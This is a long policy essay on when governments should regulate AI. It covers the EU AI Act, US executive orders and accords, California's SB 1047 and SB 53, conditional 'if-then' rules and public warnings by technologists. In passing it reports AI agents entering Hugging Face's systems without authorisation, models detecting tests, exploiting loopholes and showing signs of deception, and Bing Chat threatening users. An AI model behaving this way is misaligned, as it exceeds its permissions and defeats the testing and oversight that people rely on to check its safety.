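The 26 months for general-purpose models look quick only because Parliament added the chapter to a bill that was already two years old. The law entered into force in August 2024, 53 months after the Commission began its first public consultation in February 2020. If the Commission had begun consulting only after ChatGPT's release and moved at the same pace, the law would have entered into force in about May 2027. Public alarm might have sped up the work, but the 2021 draft probably still saved a year or two, even though it contained almost nothing about the models that caused the alarm.

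These figures are a problem for anyone who wants to wait for clear evidence before legislating. On 10 November 2026, several forecasters expected AI to outperform the best human AI researchers during 2027. A parliament that adopted its first position that day and then moved as fast as the EU did on general-purpose models could start fining companies around the end of 2029.

### What lasted from the 2021 draft

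Much of the Commission's early draft survived. Parliament's text of June 2023 kept the draft's basic approach, according to Sidley's *European Parliament Adopts AI Act Compromise Text Covering Foundation and Generative AI* (2023). The final law still has the levels of risk, the bans and the product-safety checks. Legislators had to redo the parts that depended on the state of AI technology. Both the Council and Parliament deleted the list of programming techniques from the "future proof" definition of AI before the law passed. The draft had left enforcement to national authorities, which the Commission thought might need between one and 25 staff each, but the final law gave the Commission sole charge of enforcing the rules on general-purpose models.

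But the oldest part of the law, its duties for high-risk AI, will now apply last. These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026 for listed uses such as recruitment, and a year later for products. In July, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them by 16 months for the listed uses and by 12 months for products. Its preamble attributes the delay to late technical standards and slow national authorities.

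Employers had used software to rank applicants for years, so ignorance about AI does not explain this delay well. The draft set aims such as accuracy and human oversight, and left standards bodies to work out what a company had to do to meet them. That work took longer than legislators had allowed for. Early drafting is therefore worth less if nobody starts early on the technical details too.

The same Omnibus shows that legislators can add a rule faster when there is already a law to amend. It bans AI systems that make sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a press release on the EU diplomatic service's website, dates the Commission's proposal for the Omnibus to November 2025. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that the ban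 started to apply on 2 December 2026. A little over a year is fast by EU standards, and legislators managed it because the Act already had a list of banned practices, a scale of fines and authorities to enforce them.

They had also learned from the mistake of 2021, so the ban does not depend only on a maker's intentions. William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026) explains that the ban also bars a company from selling a general image tool if such pictures are a foreseeable and repeatable result and the company lacks adequate safeguards.

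### The American order of 2023

The United States started later than the EU but moved faster. President Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023, 11 months after ChatGPT's release. It required developers to report to the government on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. It also covered companies that rented out very large computing clusters.

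President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office and less than 15 months after it was signed. Congress had never voted on it, so he could cancel it on his own. The order was an attempt to have a rule ready before models reached its threshold, but it was revoked at about the time they did. Few models, if any, had reached the threshold by then, and three months later estimates put two publicly available models above it.

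Parts of the executive order outlasted its revocation. The Commerce Department had set up an AI Safety Institute to test models, and in June 2025 the new administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation instead of closing it. State legislators also copied the order's threshold of 10²⁶ operations.

### California's SB 1047

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a California state senator, introduced SB 1047. Its core requirement, in Mowshowitz's summary, was that anyone who spent $100 million on a model would have to create, publish and follow safety protocols of their own choosing. The bill would also have required developers to be able to turn off the models they controlled, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). It would have protected whistleblowers and let the attorney general sue companies that broke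 the rules, as CFO Dive reports. It would also have created a state board to oversee the most advanced models.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), he argued that a law aimed only at the largest models could give people a false sense of security, since smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He objected that the bill ignored whether a system involved sensitive data or critical decisions. He also wanted rules based on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of what AI systems can do.

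Newsom wrote that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. But his second complaint leads back to the EU's 2021 approach, in which the rules depend on how a system is used. A developer of a general-purpose model cannot list its uses in advance, which is why the EU had to add a chapter. His point about small models is better, but large models have usually been the first to show a new ability, so a law that covers only them would at least give early warning.

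In a statement on the California State Senate's website, Wiener replied that Newsom had called the risks urgent while urging caution, and had faulted the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough. Wiener also said that companies' voluntary commitments "are not enforceable". California had a lot at stake, since by Newsom's count it was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies.

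In the 30 days before the veto, Newsom had signed 17 bills on generative AI, according to Orrick's *California Gov. Newsom Vetoes Controversial Frontier AI Bill* (2024). They covered matters such as election deepfakes and copies of actors' likenesses, so he was willing to regulate harms that people had already seen. For harms not yet seen, he asked a group of experts to propose new guardrails. Fortune (2024) notes that the group's leader, the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, had publicly opposed SB 1047 and ran an AI company that had raised $230 million.

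### Which ideas survived

In its June 2025 report, the group nevertheless recommended several things Wiener had wanted: public disclosure of safety practices, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. Wiener put these into a new bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed exactly a year after the veto. The law took effect on 1 January 2026.

SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Newsom accepted it even though his chief objection to the earlier bill had been that it was based on size. Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. They must report critical incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

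SB 53 left out the duties in SB 1047 that would have cost companies most. It does not require companies to be able to shut a model down or to undergo outside audits, and it creates no state board. SB 1047 had given companies 72 hours to report an incident. SB 53 mostly requires companies to disclose information. This is less than Wiener first asked for, but it is useful to a state that does not yet know which safeguards work, because officials can compare what companies promise with what happens.

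New York's RAISE Act went through a similar process. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after negotiating changes that removed this ban and brought the law close to SB 53. The final law still includes the 72-hour deadline. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

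As introduced in 2025, another Californian bill, SB 813, would have let the state license private bodies to certify AI developers, and would have given certified developers some protection from lawsuits. This resembles Joy's 2006 proposal to let an actuary's judgement replace a regulator's approval. Private certifiers could bring expertise that a state agency lacks, but they would compete for the developers' business. Credit-rating agencies were in the same position before the financial crisis of 2008, and they gave high ratings to bad investments.

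Colorado's AI Act of 2024 suggests that the fate of an AI law depends on more than when it was written. Like the EU's first draft, the act concentrated on high-risk uses. Legislators wrote it after ChatGPT's release, but it fared worse than the EU's draft. In May 2026 Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement based mainly on notices to the public. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, said the replacement removed important safety and testing requirements, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

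### Agents in real systems

In July 2026 a large number of OpenAI's AI agents entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, without authorisation. Agents are programs that carry out tasks with little supervision. Anthropic also had safety incidents. These were small examples of the loss of control that McCarthy's colleagues had discussed beside Lake Como in 1972.

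The EU's enforcement powers began within weeks, on 2 August. The Commission could then evaluate general-purpose models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The timing owed as much to luck as to foresight, since legislators had fixed the date two years earlier. Stan (2026) pointed out in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit that evaluates models had only 36 staff. The Omnibus directs the Commission to give its AI Office enough permanent experts.

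By late November the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), published by the campaign group Future of Life Institute, adds that an open letter urged the EU to verify companies' claims itself. Questions were a modest result after eight years of work, but the Commission could ask them under a law that carried penalties, and no American federal agency had a comparable law for the most powerful models.

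In the United States, Trump ordered a voluntary scheme in June under which the government could examine advanced models before release. On 29 September he and executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) and Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) describe its four layers. Companies agree to monitor their models during training and use, partly to stop the models from hacking. An internal team checks that the monitoring works, outside auditors check it again, and an independent committee of the board reads the audits and makes sure managers fix the problems.

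Trump called the industry accord "morally binding", but it has no enforcement mechanism. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*, reports that the vice president praised working with companies rather than regulating them. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as an instruction to press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves". A report summarised in IANS's *US AI primacy strategy faces oversight gap* criticises the government for still depending on assurances from the companies it is supposed to check.

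Companies could start on the accord the next day, without the EU's lead time, and it includes outside audits, an idea that California had dropped. A public promise may also have some legal force, because the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive consumers. The FTC opened an investigation into several AI companies around the same time. But the accord does not cover the wider industry. Auditors can fail a company only if its commitments are precise, and critics doubt that the accord's terms are clear or strict enough.

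On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. It has 120 days, until about the beginning of February 2027, to report on the risks and opportunities. By November the group was considering whether existing liability laws could hold AI companies to account. Officials could have commissioned research on that question without human-level AI or even ChatGPT, in 2009, when the AAAI panel raised liability for autonomous systems.

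### Better arguments, stronger opponents

Nearness did improve the content of the debate. In 2021 European officials could not say what a rule for general-purpose models should require. By 2026 legislators on both sides of the Atlantic were arguing about reporting deadlines, audits and safeguards in image tools, and they had real incidents to argue from. McCarthy's prediction that people would know more was correct. (Whether they should fix such rules in advance, to apply once a model shows a dangerous ability, is a separate dispute.)

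He did not consider how many people's money or power would by then depend on the answer. In the United States, much of the argument moved from what AI rules should contain to who may make them. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. That December Trump signed an order creating a task force solely to challenge such laws in court. The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In July 2026 the FTC asked for comments on a policy statement that would treat some state laws as overridden.

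The companies' argument has some merit. California and New York have different reporting deadlines, Illinois has taken up its own bill, SB 315, and a model released on the internet reaches every state at once, so one national law would be simpler. But until Congress passes one, cancelling the state rules would leave very little in their place.

The approach of human-level AI has strengthened supporters of regulation as well as its opponents. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026, partly because voters were concerned about AI and data centres, according to *Financial Times* voter surveys cited in Uuk's newsletter. Politicians could hardly have won votes on AI in 2016. The public's interest may fade, or shift from dangerous models to electricity prices, but for now it gives legislators a reason to act, which Joy's readers never did.

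A House bill has already changed, possibly as a result. In June, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a framework that would override state AI laws for three years (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). Their FRONTIER Act would stop states from placing new duties on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. On 19 November Trahan published an outline that would keep stricter state laws and override only weaker ones. California's SB 1047 had covered all three subjects in 2024, so the new Congress will mostly be deciding who may impose requirements that California legislators had already drafted.

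## How to decide when to act, 2014 to 2026

In July 2014 the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord suggested dividing up the work of AI policy, and in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* he asked how the value of an hour's work depends on when somebody does it. Existential risks are dangers, such as human extinction, from which humanity could never recover. People who argue about whether AI policy is premature often treat it as a single job to be done either now or later.

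### Which work, and when

Ord's reason for waiting is what he calls nearsightedness, meaning that the further away a danger is, the harder it is to see how likely it is and what would help. Someone might spend ten years trying to make self-improving AI safe, then learn that another danger was greater, that mainstream researchers would have done the work anyway, or that she should have worked on policy. She could not have known this in advance, but by starting so early she left more to luck than she needed to. A real example is MIRI's early hope of reading a machine's goals from its code, which nobody can do with a language model.

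Other kinds of work are worth more when people do them early. A movement heading in the wrong direction gains more by correcting course now than in ten years. Training, better organisation and political influence are useful for longer if people acquire them sooner. People recruited early can also recruit others, and Ord thought an hour of early recruiting might well produce a hundred hours of work later. Finally, some jobs have to be done in sequence, like the storeys of a skyscraper, and extra workers at the end can't make up for a late start. Ord was least certain about this reason, because the business examples he knew of suggested a head start of only a couple of years.

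He guessed that specific research done in 2014 was quite plausibly worth less than a tenth of the same research done later, while work on direction or growth might be worth ten times as much. He allowed for exceptions, because some early technical research is needed to find out whether a danger is real or to make the subject respectable enough to attract other scientists.

Ord's advice depended on having plenty of time, as he expected something like 25 to 35 years to pass before most of the risk from AI arrived. For anyone who accepts the November 2026 forecasts for 2027, the same reasoning now favours direct work, because new recruits would have little time to contribute enough to justify the effort of finding them. Work that must be done in sequence, such as the technical standards that delayed the EU's duties for high-risk AI, also becomes more urgent.

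Governments' inability to see far ahead is mostly a problem for detailed rules. Trained staff, testing methods and contacts with other governments are useful whatever the technology turns out to be. *Radical Optionality*, from the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a legal research group, makes a similar case for building government capacity now. Its premises are that there is a real possibility, within ten years, of AI that changes society as much as the industrial revolution did, and that it is deeply uncertain what such AI could do.

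### A worked example

A small calculation shows how these considerations trade off. It is only illustrative, and all its numbers are invented.

Suppose the loss is 100 if human-level AI arrives with no fitting rule in force. A legislature that writes a rule today knows little about the system that will arrive, so the rule has a 0.3 chance of fitting it. A rule that doesn't fit prevents none of the loss and adds 10 in wasted effort. The expected loss from writing the rule today is therefore 0.7 × 110 = 77.

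A legislature that waits will know more, and its rule will have a 0.8 chance of fitting. But the rule will be ready in time only with probability *s*, so the expected loss is 100 − 80*s*. This ignores the small extra loss from a late rule that doesn't fit, which would hardly change the result. Waiting is better than writing the rule now if *s* is above about 0.29.

McCarthy's case for waiting rested on the assumption that the warning interval would be longer than the government's lead time, and *s* is the chance that it is. In this example he would not have needed to be sure of it. Even if the late rule has only an even chance of being ready, the expected loss from waiting is 60, which is less than 77.

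The legislature's third choice is to spend 2 on preparation, such as hiring experts, developing tests and drafting possible rules. If this raises *s* from 0.5 to 0.75, the expected loss falls to 2 + 100 − 60 = 42. The preparation would be worthwhile if it cost less than 20.

Other assumptions give other answers:

| Assumptions | Rule now | Wait | Prepare, then rule | Lowest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
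| As above | 77 | 60 | 42 | Prepare |
| An early rule fits with probability 0.7 | 33 | 60 | 42 | Rule now |
| An unfit early rule costs a further 40 | 98 | 60 | 42 | Prepare |
| *s* is 0.2, and preparation raises it only to 0.25 | 77 | 84 | 82 | Rule now |
| *s* is 0.95, and preparation raises it only to 0.96 | 77 | 24 | 25 | Wait |

Acting now is best when people already know what a good rule looks like, or when there will be so little warning that preparation can't help much. Waiting is best when there will almost certainly be enough time. For a catastrophe of the kind Joy feared, the harm from a bad rule is small enough by comparison to ignore. Acting later is then better if a late rule is more likely to be ready in time and suit the problem than an early rule is to suit it.

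The example also assumes that a legislature that gets the early rule wrong is stuck with it. Suppose instead that it can try again later, with the same chances as a legislature that waited. The expected loss from acting now is then 0.7 × (10 + 60) = 49, which is lower than the expected loss from waiting. This remains true even if the early mistake makes a timely correction harder, as long as the chance of a timely correction stays above about 0.3. This supports Collingridge's advice to prefer decisions that are easy to correct. The EU did roughly this when it regulated general-purpose models by adding a chapter to an unfinished bill. The danger is that a bad rule convinces people the problem is solved.

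Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reject this kind of calculation. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that a probability needs either a set of similar past events, as in car insurance, or a precise model, as in poker. AI risk has neither, and estimates often differ by orders of magnitude. Narayanan and Kapoor add that nobody can reliably say what a policy would cost, or sometimes even whether it would reduce or increase the danger.

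This is a good reason not to base a law on the figure 0.3. But officials who refuse to estimate *s* still have to decide whether to wait, and waiting makes sense only if they expect to have enough time. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves advise preferring policies that stay useful, or at least harmless, if their main assumptions are wrong. Preparation does well by that standard. In the table it is never more than 9 worse than the best choice, while acting now can be 56 worse and waiting 27 worse.

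### The evidence dilemma

Officials often have to make these choices before good evidence arrives. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), which grew out of the 2023 summit of governments at Bletchley Park, called this an "evidence dilemma". It said that research on training AI moves so fast that what regulators are trying to regulate keeps changing. It also found no practical way to put even an approximate limit on the risk of unexpected failures in large systems.

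More than 100 experts, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, contributed to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). The report describes two risks that governments must choose between. Acting too early may entrench measures that don't work, while waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm. The report makes no policy recommendations, so it does not say how to choose.

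The dilemma resembles Collingridge's, but he expected people to learn a technology's effects as it spread. With AI, some of the evidence is becoming less reliable. Bengio and colleagues found that reliable safety testing before release had become harder, because models more often recognise that they are being tested and exploit loopholes in the tests. BetaKit's *Bengio-led AI safety report warns of growing risks amid rapid capability gains* describes a related "evaluation gap", in which test results poorly predict how systems perform in the real world.

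Other evidence has improved. Bengio said in a February 2026 interview, Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio*, that several concerns had been "only theoretical until this year" and that researchers had now seen early signs of deception and cheating. People therefore know more about which dangers are possible, but have more trouble showing that a particular new model is safe.

### How much evidence should a law need?

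Bommasani, Arora and 15 colleagues published *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (2024) five days before Governor Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047. They argued that "highly committal policy" should require strong evidence of the risks it addresses, because a major law passed without a clear understanding of those risks might do more harm than good. They wanted studies of marginal risk, the danger AI adds beyond that of existing tools such as search engines. They also pointed out that nobody had solid evidence for the computing thresholds in European and American rules.

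Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, objected that a high standard of evidence can prevent governments from getting the evidence. Companies hold much of it and choose what to publish. When Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened users in February 2023, the company fixed the problems but never published a report on what had caused them. Some harms are also harder to measure than others. Researchers can easily count openly offensive answers, but may miss subtler bias in how a model associates words with groups of people.

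A good record can also mislead people. The space shuttle *Challenger*'s nine successful flights helped engineers discount the warnings before it was destroyed on its tenth launch. Casper and colleagues also recalled that tobacco and fossil fuel companies had demanded more proof to delay regulation. They complained that the 2024 article did not disclose the company affiliations of five of its 17 authors. This is a reason to read the article carefully, but it does not show that the argument is wrong.

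Their answer depends on the kind of rule. They distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with AI, from process rules, which govern how they do it. A ban on a food ingredient is substantive, while a requirement to print nutrition facts on the packet is a process rule. They accept that ignorance can be a good reason to delay a ban, but think it is a reason to introduce process rules sooner, because these rules produce information and usually cost less.

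Casper and colleagues listed 15 measures of this kind, including registration of powerful models, outside risk assessments, incident reports and whistleblower protection. By their count in February 2025, the EU had nine in full and five in part. The United States had one in full, its AI Safety Institute, and had partly proposed two more.

In the worked example, measures like these count as preparation. They help officials learn sooner that a danger is coming and give them a better idea of what to require. But companies may leave important information out of their documents. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice that warns firms against writing down dangers, because a court may later see the documents. They therefore want compulsory records that regulators can read in full and courts can compare between companies. Their claim that the cost of registration is practically negligible is less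 convincing, since an outside assessment of a new model takes skilled people, who are in short supply.

The two sides disagreed less than they seemed to. Bommasani and colleagues had also asked for more transparency and early warning in 2024, and had suggested a registry of capable models, though they said little about what regulators should make mandatory. In July 2025 a larger group, including most of the same authors, published *Advancing Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* in *Science* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, 2025). Rishi Bommasani said in Stanford HAI's *Top Scholars Call for Evidence-Based Approach to AI Policy* (2025) that policy should help produce evidence faster, to avoid "being paralyzed" by the lack of it. He acknowledged that people had used the demand for evidence to obstruct regulation. He wanted companies to have incentives to let outsiders test models before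 release, and to publish how much time and access the testers had.

Newsom's expert group reached much the same position in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). The group cited the evidence dilemma and studied measures such as disclosure and access for independent researchers because of gaps in the evidence. Fei-Fei Li, who led the group, co-wrote both of Bommasani's papers. Newsom had vetoed SB 1047 partly because he wanted more evidence, and SB 53 gave California a way to collect it.

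By August 2026, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) was also asking governments to make leading developers report evidence that researchers could use. It is easier to agree that companies should report than to agree on what they must report. After OpenAI's agents entered Hugging Face's systems, LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* warned that the EU's duty to report serious incidents has important limits, and that similar events might go unreported if officials interpret it narrowly. Its other examples were the RubyGems incident of May 2026 and a breach of an Australian government health portal in June, both of which came to light later. A reporting rule can therefore also be poorly matched to the risks, although it is easier to fix than a ban.

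### Resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor recommend making resilience the main aim of AI policy. They mean a society's capacity to deal with harm, including its ability to keep working after a shock. Governments would act before harm occurs, mainly by strengthening what AI might damage. This approach does not require predicting exactly which model will cause trouble.

In "AI as Normal Technology" (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly through the economy, as electricity did, and to remain under human control. They therefore worry more about inequality, concentrated power and weakened democracy than about a superintelligence escaping human control. But they accept that experts will go on disagreeing, so they sort policies by whether each would help whichever view is right. Research funding, technical expertise in government, incident reporting and whistleblower protection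 would help either way. Releasing powerful models for anyone to download might make society more resilient if AI is a normal technology, but would make a dangerous superintelligence harder to control. Narayanan and Kapoor cautiously favour such releases for now, and want governments to be ready to change course.

"AI as Normal Technology" opposes nonproliferation, which means limiting who can have powerful AI. It argues that enforcement would have to become harsher over time, because many organisations know how to build such AI and the cost keeps falling. A society that relied on these limits would also be badly exposed if a model leaked. Moravec made a similar argument against Joy in 2000.

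In May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan argued in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* that limits on access might gain governments only a few months, because models that anyone can download were only months behind the best closed ones. They said governments should use that time to test the defences of hospitals, schools and power grids, and to screen orders for synthetic DNA. They pointed out that automated tools had long been able to find software flaws on a scale no person could match, and that defenders had learned to use them. They conceded that attackers had the advantage for a while when the internet was new, and expected some institutions to be at real risk again.

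They also explained why governments had done so little of this. Resilience needs legislation, money and cooperation between many agencies, while a president can restrict a few AI companies with one order. A government that does this ordinary work badly may therefore wait until only drastic measures seem possible.

Resilience works against many attacks by people, since defenders can patch most software and contain most outbreaks, but it works less well against a disaster that nobody survives to learn from. Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system works against its makers' intentions on a huge scale, a speculative risk. They argue that organisations would give a system important decisions only after it had proved reliable in less important ones. But a system that recognises tests may behave well until it has more power. And the agents that entered Hugging Face's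 systems did so while OpenAI was still testing them, before anyone had trusted them with important decisions. The damage was limited and repairable, as resilience requires, though nobody had planned it that way.

### Conditional rules

A conditional rule is another answer to the evidence dilemma. People agree in advance on what must happen if a stated capability or event appears, and most of the rule has no effect until then. Holden Karnofsky, who had helped METR develop the idea in 2023, gave the general form in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024): if a model has capability X, the developer must have protections Y in place or delay the model until they are ready.

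His main example is an AI that can coach someone with no special expertise through making a weapon of mass destruction. The "tripwire" might be a model that gives a malicious person with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months a greater than 10% chance of success. Once a model reaches it, the developer must make sure that determined users can't get such advice, and must store the model's files so securely that terrorists are very unlikely to steal them. If the developer can't do both, it should neither release the model nor keep it.

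People can support a conditional rule without agreeing on when AI will reach the capability that triggers it. Someone who expects the capability next year thinks the rule will soon matter, while someone who expects it in 50 years thinks the rule will require little more than regular testing. In September 2024, Bommasani and colleagues proposed a similar idea, a blueprint that would match particular capabilities and harms to policy responses. With a conditional rule, companies also know what protections to build, and testers have a definite question to answer.

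A government with such a rule does not have to start drafting when the danger appears, so its lead time could shrink from years to weeks. But someone has to write the required protections in advance, knowing less than people will know later. Conditional rules also depend heavily on the tests. Suppose, in the worked example, that a conditional rule has a 0.6 chance of fitting and testers have a 0.9 chance of noticing the danger in time. The expected loss is 100 × (1 − 0.54) = 46, nearly as good as preparing and writing the rule later. If testers have only a 0.5 chance of noticing in time, the loss is 70, which is worse than waiting.

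### Can anyone tell when the condition is met?

A test can show that a model is able to do something, but failing the test doesn't prove that the model is unable to, because it might do better with a different prompt, more training or extra tools. A model might also do well only because it has memorised similar questions. Nobody can responsibly run the most informative experiment, which would be to give untrained people an AI model and see whether they could make and release a weapon. Testers therefore use easier substitutes, such as questions about biology, and assume that a model that fails these would also fail at the real task.

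Karnofsky suggests a safety margin that makes protections compulsory when a model comes close to the tripwire. This helps if models improve gradually and perform as well as they can in tests, but it helps less if a model detects that it is being tested. In December 2026 OpenAI said that its newer models increasingly detect tests and adapt their answers, according to the *AI safety* page of the news aggregator AIAIAI.FYI. A wide enough margin would still catch many such models, but it would also delay many harmless ones.

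Regulators can avoid some of these difficulties by measuring the computing used in training instead. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* credits the American order of 2023 with showing that governments can administer reporting rules based on this measure. But *Beyond Training* (2026) found that every threshold rule it compared, like the EU's, leaves a gap by placing no duty on developers for the computing a model uses when it answers. It recommends using training compute only to pick out models that deserve a closer look.

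*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) instead defines the models to audit as those no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of tests. This definition moves with the technology, so nobody has to keep updating a threshold. But it can miss a specialised model that scores poorly overall yet is dangerous in one field.

People also have to act when the condition is met. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, lists conditions that someone worried about AI might have written in 2020. For example, developers should pause if an AI appears to deceive people or pretends to share its makers' aims. The post argues that models have since done or nearly done everything on the list, and that companies should therefore pause now.

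People may have grown used to warning signs that would once have alarmed them, or they may have learned that a model can deceive someone in a laboratory experiment without being able to do much harm. If the latter, the imagined rule was a bad one. Both explanations are probably partly true, and if the rule had been written down in 2020, somebody would at least have had to explain why it no longer applied. A useful condition therefore has to specify how much of a behaviour counts and who decides.

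### When companies rewrite their own conditions

Until recently, companies wrote nearly all of these rules for themselves. In 2025, 12 companies published or updated documents on how they would manage the risks of more capable models, according to Bengio and colleagues. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) credits the companies with more testing than any law required. But they also choose which risks to cover and how to measure them, and can revise their promises without anyone else's consent. When one company weakens its rules, its competitors have a commercial reason to weaken theirs.

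When Karnofsky described Anthropic's policy in 2024, the company had promised to pause development if its protections were not ready. Anthropic dropped that promise in a new version of the policy in February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

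Karnofsky had foreseen part of the problem and suggested that early commitments could include an escape clause for when a rival that did not follow the rules was close to building a more capable model. This is reasonable for one company, since stopping alone may only give the lead to someone less careful. But if every leading company has such a clause, none of them has to stop when the race is close, which is when the promise matters most.

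Karnofsky also wrote that voluntary commitments would not be enough in the long run, and hoped that companies would try out rules that governments could later enforce. That has partly happened, since California's SB 53 holds large developers to their own safety frameworks. The state can't stop a company from weakening its framework, but the company has to publish the change and its reasons within 30 days.

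Governments could also bind each other. *There is a solution to AI's existential risk problem*, another LessWrong post, proposes a treaty under which states would act together if anyone found capabilities in a leading model that they had agreed were dangerous. The obvious objection is that states would race to get as close as possible to those capabilities and hope they could stop in time. The post replies that once the most powerful countries had signed, each would have an interest in checking that the others complied. But they might not be able to check reliably, because inspectors would have to use the same imperfect tests as everyone else.

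In late 2026 Anthropic postponed the first stage of training for its next leading model by six weeks, until January, according to *Anthropic slows its next AI as calls to pace AI converge* (Linford, 2026). It also asked Congress to consider an initial wait of 60 to 90 days before developers use significantly more capable models to help improve future ones. This would be a conditional rule, in which a new level of capability would trigger a delay. Sixty days may be enough to test a model, but it is far shorter than the EU's lead time for a new law. The delay would be most useful if the law already stated what a developer must do when the tests go badly.

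## Public warnings by technologists and their effect, 2023 to 2026

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed the wait of 60 to 90 days in the second of two essays urging his own industry to slow down. Like Joy in 2000, he was warning the public about work that he and his colleagues were doing. Others had done so before him. In 2023 two open letters appeared, and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, left Google to speak about the dangers. A statement against superintelligence followed in October 2025, and a letter from AI company employees in July 2026. Many of these people knew far more about AI than Joy did, and governments gradually gained laws they could use to respond.

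| Warning | Request | Addressed to | Relevant law at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joy, April 2000 | Give up the most dangerous technologies | Scientists and society at large | None written for AI |
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Stop training systems stronger than GPT-4 for six months | AI companies, then governments | EU AI Act, still in draft |
| Hinton, May 2023 | Work harder on keeping AI under control | Scientists, companies and governments | EU AI Act, still in draft |
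| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Treat the risk as a global priority | Nobody in particular | EU AI Act, still in draft |
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Prohibit superintelligence until scientists and the public accept it | Nobody in particular | EU duties for general-purpose models, without fines; California's SB 53, signed but not in force |
| Employees' letter, July 2026 | Develop ways to slow automated AI research | The US government | SB 53; EU fines available within days |
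| Amodei, September 2026 | Put evaluators inside companies, agree on limits, cooperate internationally | Companies and governments | SB 53 and the EU's fines |

### The warnings of 2023

The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published the first letter in March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. The signatories asked AI laboratories to stop training more powerful systems for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. They included leading researchers such as Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, as well as Elon Musk, who had registered a new AI company that month and could gain from a delay at OpenAI. The text, which Longterm Wiki reproduces, includes a question that could have come from Joy, about whether people should develop "nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us".

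No leading laboratory agreed to pause. *What open letters have been written about AI safety?* notes that research continued and that current systems are substantially more powerful than the original GPT-4. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in April 2023 that his company was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, but he said this while criticising the pause letter, so his remark is poor evidence that the letter worked.

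The letter had a clearer effect in Brussels, where the European Parliament already had an AI bill to amend. No legislature had one when Joy's essay appeared. In April a group of members, including the two leading Parliament's work on the AI Act, published a reply. They found parts of the letter alarmist but shared some of its concerns, promised rules for very powerful AI and called for a global summit. Two months later, Parliament adopted its duties for foundation models. The members had been working on the law long before the letter, and ChatGPT had already given them a reason to change it, so the letter probably only added pressure.

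Hinton had better credentials than Joy for this warning. He had shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for work on the neural networks behind today's AI. He had expected machines to become smarter than people in 30 to 50 years or more, but the new language models changed his mind. One of his reasons was that copies of a digital model can learn different things and share what they learn, as if 10,000 people all knew whatever any one of them found out. This resembles Joy's argument about technologies that copy themselves, but Hinton was describing software that already existed.

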